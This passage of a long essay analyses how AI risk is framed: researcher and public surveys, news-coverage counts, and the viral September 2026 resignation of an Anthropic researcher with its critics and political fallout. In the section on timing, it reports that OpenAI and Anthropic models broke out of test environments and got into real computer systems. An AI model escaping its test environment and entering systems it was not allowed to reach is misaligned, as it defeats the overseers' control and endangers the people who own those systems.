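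In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls this a corrective to "media hype". Karanam did most of the sorting of answers, and the 3% figure for existential risk depends a lot on how the team sorted them. They used 51 categories, with separate ones for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Added to existential risk, these come to as much as 12%, more than malicious use. The true total may be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories. The team also split up present harms. Misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality add up to as much as 28%, so present harms lead whether the categories are separate or combined.

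About 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. The two groups agreed much more about possible harms, with both ranking disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. Two-thirds of the researchers also said that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

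AI has advanced a great deal since the summer of 2024, so this baseline is getting old. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide a newer one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk three times between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the specialists saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Asked to pick the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading risks were chosen only about twice as often as they would have been by chance.

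On average, the same specialists estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

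*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that concern is no longer confined to a small group of campaigners. It doesn't show that most researchers hold the extinction framing, because someone could want a slowdown to protect jobs or to keep hackers from getting better tools.

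### The 5% estimate

The most famous survey result comes from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group close to the AI safety movement, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. One version of its main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

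The 5% and the 3.4% are compatible, although people on both sides cite them as if they contradict each other. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about fraud, which is happening now and which they may be able to do something about. Their concern about extinction would show up in answers to the AI Impacts question but not in the UCL figure, which includes only people who put extinction first.

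Neither number is very precise. The published version of the AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), presents the answers as educated guesses by people whose expertise is in AI research. People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". The difference between 3% and 5% is tiny compared with the effect of changing the format, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

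### Who answers a survey

Surveys can select for certain views, just as funders do. Suppose 20% of a field is alarmed about AI, and 30% of the alarmed researchers answer a survey about it, compared with 10% of the rest. Of every 100 researchers invited, six alarmed and eight unalarmed people reply, so the survey would overstate the alarmed share as 43% even if everyone answered honestly.

An audience at Harvard gives some idea of how large this effect can be. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, people who had chosen to attend gave a median answer of about 50% to a question closely based on the AI Impacts one. That is ten times the researchers' median, although a few differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI may account for some of the gap.

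AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that its own median of 5% didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 15% of those it contacted did. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few dropped out when asked about extinction. The best evidence is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

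That check can't detect people who didn't reply because they consider the whole subject silly. AI Impacts knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be 10% of those who didn't reply. Even if they were, and all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. On one of its sets of extinction questions, the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median.

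The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. The team expects some self-selection, which could have favoured people interested in responsibility and social effects, the subjects the team studies. AI Impacts points out the low response rate in its *FAQ* while defending its own survey against a rival, but its arithmetic is right.

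*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. One explanation is that the arguments for concern are persuasive but many experts haven't heard them. Another is that people who find the arguments silly stop reading. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same reading to a random half of the unfamiliar experts and then surveying everyone again.

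### What the public thinks

When polled, most Americans say AI might destroy humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Even more, 63%, thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. In a September 2026 poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

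Few people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, about the same as natural disasters, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. The countries and years differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 9% and 53%. People who have never worried about AI wiping out humanity can still find it "somewhat likely" once an interviewer suggests it.

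King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK are worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten think it will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five expects civil unrest. Opinium carried out the fieldwork in the second half of April 2026.

The public and the experts are closer on regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. By this measure, few people accept the framing that AI risk is overstated, although people who want rules in general may still dislike a particular rule.

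### What the news covered

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos published two studies in 2025 that measure how often news articles mention different risks of AI. For the first, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, they gathered links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 articles from national news outlets. They then used an OpenAI model to pick out the articles that described negative effects of AI, summarise each effect and categorise it.

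That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) mentioned a risk to society, such as job losses or election lies, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems or violations of rights. Effects on people's minds, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, harmful content in 8.3%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the AI articles the team downloaded.

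The share of articles mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it somewhat more often (9.1%) than left-wing ones (6.8%). In Oceania, the share in right-wing outlets was 23.1%, but they were only a very small part of the sample there.

The second study has a narrower sample and better sorting. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used 12,385 articles from six countries and the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists. This table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories:

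| Country | Economy, society and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

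This scheme classifies extinction under failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that also includes software that isn't capable or robust enough for its job. The category appeared in 20.0% of American articles. Within it, left-wing American outlets tended to write that ChatGPT's safeguards were flimsy, while right-wing outlets were more likely to write about human extinction.

Right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing ones. Many of the right-wing articles complained about chatbots biased against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down Black applicants and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Counting articles by category can therefore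 hide differences in who outlets think the victims are and what they want done.

Right-wing outlets also wrote more about malicious use (43.1%, against 36.2% on the left) and much less about the economy, society and the environment (25.7%, against 36.7%). Right-wing outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific websites could have a large effect on these numbers.

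Both studies leave out paywalled articles, including those in some of the newspapers that ministers and executives read most. They also stop in October 2024. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the autumn of 2026, when headlines about extinction were far more common.

### Comparing the coverage with the baseline

The first news study and the UCL survey overlap in time, and several of their categories are similar. The last column of the table below is the share of news articles that mentioned a risk divided by the share of researchers who named it as their main worry. Where two UCL categories match one news category, the table uses the sum of their shares.

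| Risk | News articles | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 13.6% | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| Economic harm (jobs and inequality) | 25.3% | up to 10.9% | at least 2.3 |
| Extinction and loss of control | 7.2% | up to 7.4% | at least 1.0 |
| Environment and energy | 1.9% | up to 2.7% | at least 0.7 |

Most of the ratios are above 1 because an article can mention many risks, whereas each researcher was asked for one worry. So the ratios mean little individually, but they can be compared with each other. Extinction has one of the lowest ratios, but it should have one of the highest if the news had exaggerated it relative to what researchers worry about. Its ratio would rise to 2.1 if we counted only the researchers who named existential risk itself and not those who worried about control, but that is still below the ratios for privacy and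 bias.

This comparison is rough. In the first news study, the team checked a sample of the model's work and found about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category, which matters a great deal for a category as small as 7%. The table also counts a front-page story about human extinction the same as a passing mention on page 20, so extinction could easily have had more than its share of the big headlines without the table showing it.

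The choice of baseline matters even more in judging whether newspapers said too much. AI Impacts found that about half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and one could argue that a danger of that size deserves much more than 7% of the articles. Someone who starts from the 3.4% will find 7% generous.

Saeri and colleagues' survey of specialists used the same MIT repository as the second news study, so the two can also be compared. Malicious use ranks high in both. The clearest mismatch is over-reliance on AI, which came eighth of 24 among the specialists' top concerns but belongs to the category that newspapers covered least (9.3% of articles). The specialists' second-biggest concern, the centralisation of power, can't be compared because the news study groups it with jobs, culture and the environment.

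### How newsrooms choose

The AI Impacts survey produced dozens of results, including how respondents felt about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on one of them, the 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The UCL survey would have been harder to turn into a headline, since its main finding is that researchers worry about many different things.

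Warnings of extinction often have several of the qualities journalists learn to look for in a story, including a prominent speaker. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) identifies its source by employer, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports on people described in the headline as pioneers. The same estimate from an unknown lecturer would have been much less newsworthy. Conflict also makes a story more newsworthy, and the CBS story had some because a colleague of the researcher had just resigned over similar concerns.

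News coverage favours novelty, so the tenth biased hiring program is less newsworthy than the first, and the same is true of the tenth warning of doom. A repeated warning becomes news again when someone unexpected gives it or when it comes with a higher number. This rewards campaigners who can find a new and famous person to repeat what others have said, as the organisers of the open letters did.

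Reporters on a deadline also need sources they can reach quickly, which favours AI companies, think tanks and campaign groups with press officers over people such as those denied a loan by an algorithm. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, found that about a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge studied a decade of Canadian newspaper coverage up to 2021 and found that it favoured business and government voices and gave little room to critics. Both studies analysed coverage from before ChatGPT, when the people quoted mostly promised growth. Organised groups are easier for reporters to reach, and extinction campaigners have since organised too, partly with grants and newsroom fellowships that philanthropists pay for.

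The desk that handles a story also affects how it is framed. A business reporter who covers a new AI model will call investors and analysts, and a political reporter will call legislators. A story about software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments may go to a social affairs reporter who never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Studies that find articles by searching for AI terms, such as the one by Allaham and colleagues, would miss that story, so they may undercount present harms.

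Small preferences at each step can add up. If 34 out of 1,000 researchers name extinction as their main worry, as in the UCL survey, and reporters are five times as likely to quote those 34 as anyone else, they will supply 15% of the quotes instead of 3.4%. This can happen even if no reporter believes in the danger. It also doesn't depend on a rule about giving each side equal space, as the false balance in older climate coverage did.

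The measured coverage suggests that these preferences favour other stories as well as extinction, such as fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift, which have a famous victim, or a wrongful arrest, which has a sympathetic victim and a police force to blame. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas of newsworthiness, or the influence of the technology industry, may explain why coverage was so similar around the world. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't interview editors or look at the stories that editors turned down.

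### Does talk of extinction crowd out other risks?

Many people who favor the present-harms framing object to extinction stories mainly because they think these stories draw attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits. They then said how much various dangers of AI worried them.

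People who had read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias or job losses. If the headlines had distracted them from immediate harms, as critics fear, that concern should have fallen. People were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

These experiments are strong evidence of how headlines affect individual readers over a few minutes, but they can't show what months of such headlines would do. They also don't measure competition for money and political time. Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk at once, but funders and legislators have to choose. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups, and a legislator who is equally worried about both dangers may have room for only one bill.

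Erich Grunewald looked for effects of that kind in a 2023 essay, *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. The essay examines new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. None showed the decline one would expect if the extinction framing's rise that year had been taking resources away from that work. The essay also compares AI with environmentalism, where concern about climate change doesn't seem to have ruined other green causes. Grunewald considered no single piece of this evidence conclusive.

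Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. In 2025, foundations promised $500 million for Humanity AI, far more than the grants that launched Timnit Gebru's institute, and California passed the first American state law on AI companion chatbots. Campaigns against data centres, which are about electricity and water, had their best year yet in 2026, when the risk of extinction also reached the front pages.

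The rapid growth of interest in AI as a whole weakens all of this evidence. Suppose funding for work on present harms would have tripled without any talk of extinction, but only doubled with it. Every chart would show growth, even though funding was a third lower than it would otherwise have been. Detecting that loss would require a comparison, perhaps between countries where the extinction framing caught on early and similar ones where it didn't, or between foundations that did and didn't adopt it.

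The news data put an upper limit on how much coverage of existential risks can have directly displaced coverage of risks to society before October 2024. In the first study by Allaham and colleagues, about 8,250 articles mentioned risks to society and about 1,180 mentioned existential risks. Even if all 1,180 had replaced articles about risks to society, there would have been only 14% more of those articles without them. The true loss must be smaller, because some articles mentioned both. A month-by-month count would be a better test, since the period includes the release of ChatGPT, both open letters and the Bletchley summit, but the published totals combine all 34 months.

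### Which risks move people to act

Readers also filter framings by deciding what to share, sign or ignore. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on harms from AI after reading about them. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to human relationships 38, while human extinction came last with 14.

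The scores rank the harms against each other, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The trial also doesn't show that Britons don't care about extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so their concerns affected their behaviour as well as their answers.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues on similar grounds that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health, even if catastrophe is what worries them. The trial partly supports this advice. All the harms it tested did better than extinction, but relationships did rather poorly, and the environment, which the paper doesn't emphasise, did best. The trial was run in Britain when data centres were already a political issue, so the ranking may differ elsewhere or in another year.

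Extinction came last despite the many headlines about it and the 53% of Americans who said that AI would probably destroy humanity. People will click on a frightening story without intending to do anything about it, and editors and video makers can measure those clicks. Drew Spartz's retitled "murder" video got its millions of views that way. To sign a petition or take other action, people usually need to think that they can change the result. Someone can go to a council meeting and stop a data centre, but it is much less obvious what they can do about a superintelligence.

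Editors and campaigners may therefore favour different framings even when they are trying to reach the same readers. Messages about extinction will work very well for a campaign group that judges its success by press coverage, but a group that counts signatures will soon switch to messages about water bills. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026.

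A small turnout matters less to groups that want to persuade a few powerful people. ControlAI, the British group that sponsored the SciShow episode, has used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators can act on the danger in ways most voters can't, which may be why a framing that came last with the public has done so well with them.

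## One resignation in September 2026: why it spread and who pushed back

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in a seven-post thread that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

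*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes it hard to accuse him of exaggerating the danger to sell a product. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a hostile essay titled "Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook", grants that Coxon seems sincere.

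Sincere people had given the same warning for years, though, and far fewer people had noticed.

### What the view counts measure

Coxon's first post had 115 million views on September 9, according to Axios, and over 150 million the next afternoon, according to Forlini (2026). The blogger paddo recorded 169 million on September 13 in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and a copy of Coxon's post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows the same number. The count had risen only to 173 million by September 25, and about two-thirds of those views came in roughly the first day.

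*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got roughly 1 million. On these figures, Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's.

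The ratios are approximate. X counts how often it shows a post, and one person can see the same post many times. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but view counts don't measure how many people saw a post. The counts also cover different periods. Sharma's figure covers 48 hours, while Leike's covers more than two years. But even if Leike's post got all 6.1 million views in its first two days, Coxon's had about 25 times as many after two days.

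The figures also depend on which post in a thread people count. The third post in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views by September 10, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That is a sixth of the first post's views, but still four times Leike's total.

Sharma's message was also different. According to Tech Brew (2026), he posted a two-page, footnoted letter about "interconnected crises" beyond AI, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. His warning was therefore harder to find. At least three other prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in the same week, so readers also had more departures to keep track of.

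Even allowing for all of this, Coxon's post spread at least 20 or so times as far.

### Colleagues who agreed in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other safety researchers at the company, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

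Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton about three and a half hours after it, and Marks just over six hours after it, according to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs. Their agreement could therefore have helped the post spread during its biggest day.

paddo thinks it was the main cause, and reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to state it because others have done so, which makes it safer for the next person. Imagine ten employees who all fear the technology they are building. One will speak up regardless, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on. When the boldest employee speaks, all ten end up speaking. But if the second-boldest needs to see two colleagues go first, the boldest speaks alone and the company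 looks calm. The two groups have almost identical opinions, and one person's nerve makes the whole difference.

A cascade of this kind makes a view more visible without persuading anyone. Dan Hendrycks thought the 2023 statement on extinction had done this for the views of industry leaders. Consistent with such a cascade, Zeteo reported that several more people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spoke up after Coxon did.

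But the fear was already fairly public. More than 1,100 employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Marks, whose thread The Code archived, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this had been the point of the letter. The letter was carefully worded, however, unlike Hubinger's comments. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

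paddo also overstates the contrast with earlier cases by saying that companies had met previous resignations with silence. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike in 2024 that OpenAI had a lot more to do. What Altman didn't do was put a number on the chance that everyone would die.

The replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at these companies believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger, Benton and Marks work for the same company and hear the same arguments, so their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to three. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely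 to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

### The newspaper exclusive and the charge of coordination

Critics noticed that an exclusive *Wall Street Journal* story quoting Coxon came out 18 minutes before his thread. Three accounts that post about AI policy then shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo, who attributes the finding only to "skeptics". *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Coxon began a media tour the same day and that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

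The exclusive was certainly arranged in advance, because the newspaper had to know about the resignation to quote Coxon on it. People who leave an employer with something to say often do this. It probably helped the story spread by giving other newsrooms a report they could trust and follow up. But it can't fully explain the spread, because other people have also left with a major newspaper's help. Geoffrey Hinton explained his departure from Google to the *New York Times* in 2023, and Zoë Hitzig announced hers from OpenAI in an opinion piece for the same paper in February 2026, two days after Sharma's letter. Hinton became a reference point for years, but Lichtenberg finds that neither his departure nor any of the other earlier warnings had an effect like Coxon's.

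The stronger accusation is that the AI safety movement organised the whole thing. In *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of that movement, describes "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plan, perhaps that morning, and asked them to amplify it. He offers no proof and considers such requests normal. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the idea of a mass political campaign. The episode looked more like a campaign because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

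Lambert thinks the requests could have included politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders did promote the warning, but the post Lambert links to came about 15 hours after Coxon's first post, when the thread had already spread worldwide.

Even if advocates or a public relations firm helped, that would explain a well-timed exclusive and some quick reposts, but not 169 million views. Campaigners ask each other for reposts all the time and almost never get a result like this. ControlAI's professional campaigners, for example, drew hardly any viewers to the group's own YouTube channel. Lambert believes nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would go.

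Coordination also has no bearing on whether Coxon meant what he wrote. The charge would be more serious if someone had written the thread for him or paid Hubinger to agree with it, but nobody has shown that either happened.

### Platform ranking

According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the first post in the thread was Coxon's first on X. He can't have had much of an audience there, so nearly all the views must have come from other people's reposts and from the software that ranks posts for X's users. Such software generally favours posts that get strong early reactions.

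That creates a feedback loop, and in a feedback loop small advantages can have enormous effects. Suppose that all three resignation posts began with 100,000 views, and that every 100 views led to a certain number of further views through reposts and recommendations. The total is then 100,000 / (1 − r), where r is the number of further views per view:

| Further views per 100 views | Total views | Similar to |
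|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 million | Sharma |
| 98.36 | 6.1 million | Leike |
| 99.94 | about 169 million | Coxon |

In this example, Coxon's post needed to be only 1.6% more contagious than Leike's to get 28 times the views. The model is crude, partly because a real post eventually runs out of new people to reach. But it shows that a 28-fold difference in views doesn't require a cause 28 times as large. A blunter first sentence, a quick reply from Hubinger, or a few well-connected reposts might each have made most of the difference. The model also implies that nobody can sensibly divide the credit among them, since removing any one might have kept the post in the low millions.

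X could settle some of this by publishing when the views came and how many came from recommendations. Outsiders can see only the total.

### Timing

Lambert compares earlier warnings about AI risk to matches struck on damp ground, and says that by September 2026 the ground had dried out. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Yudkowsky and colleagues trace the trouble at OpenAI back to May, and say the public learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Forlini, quoted by Garfinkle, also points to anxiety about jobs and data centres. On the day of the thread, OpenAI also published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

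A warning that AI might act against people's wishes sounds more credible once an AI has broken into a company. Lichtenberg describes this change using the Overton window, the range of positions the public treats as reasonable at a given time. On this account, the summer's events had persuaded some readers, who were then ready to accept what Coxon said.

The letter of July 2026 is a clear problem for the timing explanation. It came out after the first reports of OpenAI's escaped models and got plenty of coverage, but far less than Coxon's resignation. The worse details from August may account for some of the difference, and one person's resignation makes a better story than a letter from a thousand people who keep their jobs. Coxon also accused a company that had mostly escaped such criticism, as Fortune (2026) noted, although Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier.

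The most plausible explanation combines timing with early agreement from colleagues, which Leike and Sharma most clearly lacked. But it is a judgement made in hindsight about a single event. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's thread as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement since 2023, and someone predicting which of the five would break through could easily have picked Hinton's. A proper test would need a large set of similar posts, including forgotten ones, with the newspaper stories, replies and recent incidents recorded for each.

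### Critics of the thread

Many of the attacks were on Coxon himself. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Estimates of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. paddo gives four months but also a July start date, which would mean about two. The Associated Press headline overstated his time there as three years. But Coxon was describing two companies, and he had worked at the other, OpenAI, for more than two years.

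The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made that point while rejecting Coxon's conclusion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objects to lies about Coxon's career and to a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to what people inside the companies believe, but that some of his other claims are speculative and reporters too rarely distinguish the two. He also argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes.

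Other critics were suspicious of the industry. The subtitle of journalist Kat Tenbarge's *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Forlini made the more practical objection that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do.

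A separate group of critics thought the safety movement was trying to harm the industry. Tyler Johnston studied this group in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), written for the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary, and criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine were long-standing, and use of each rose sharply straight after the resignation.

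Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which had budgets of many millions of dollars for the 2026 elections, as well as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an anti-regulation group called Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. But he also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, like Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

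This is decent evidence that industry groups promoted the attacks, but weaker evidence for Johnston's larger claim that the discussion was "in large part generated and signal-boosted" by a connected web of accounts. He chose the accounts because they promoted the backlash, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from them. The sudden rise doesn't prove coordination either, since a post with 170 million views will draw criticism whether or not anyone organises it. A better study would take a random sample of critical posts, check who wrote them, add up the posts' view counts, and do the same for posts that supported Coxon.

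Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies on safety, and he treats the backlash as a threat to regulation he would like to see. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism, but he argues that the accusation of a paid campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets.

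That seems fair, and the same reasoning applies to Andreessen Horowitz, though Johnston doesn't dwell on this. If three quick reposts from AI policy accounts don't make Coxon insincere, a burst of posts from the firm doesn't make its partners insincere either.

### Open promotion and anonymous accounts

When Leading the Future attacks the safety movement under its own name, readers can look up who funds it and discount what it says, as they can with a safety charity. They couldn't do this with the anonymous accounts that reporters linked to an industry super PAC in June 2026, three months before the resignation. Those accounts deceived readers about who was speaking, even if whoever wrote the posts believed them.

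Hidden accounts also make one speaker look like several, so readers can count one opinion many times, as they might when several newspapers quote the same press release.

The same standard applies to Coxon's supporters. Advocates who shared his thread under their own names were promoting it openly, even if he had asked them to. If a safety group had used a dozen invented accounts to praise him, it would have been doing what the super PAC's accounts did.

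### The political response

Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg considers this faster and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning.

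Much of it came from people who already held these positions. Sanders had been working on his bill before Coxon resigned, and the thread gave him an audience and an insider to quote. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI gained more prominence in the public's mind that week than in the whole previous year. But that doesn't show that people agreed with Coxon, since someone who thought Coxon was ridiculous would also have had AI on their mind.

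President Trump took the other side, calling fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" on September 14. Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston had been tracking this line of attack, among others, and it now had a far larger audience than any podcast could give it. Trump soon softened his position. Reuters reported that he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

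The companies' leaders mostly sided with Coxon in their public statements. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He and Elon Musk also endorsed the idea of pacing.

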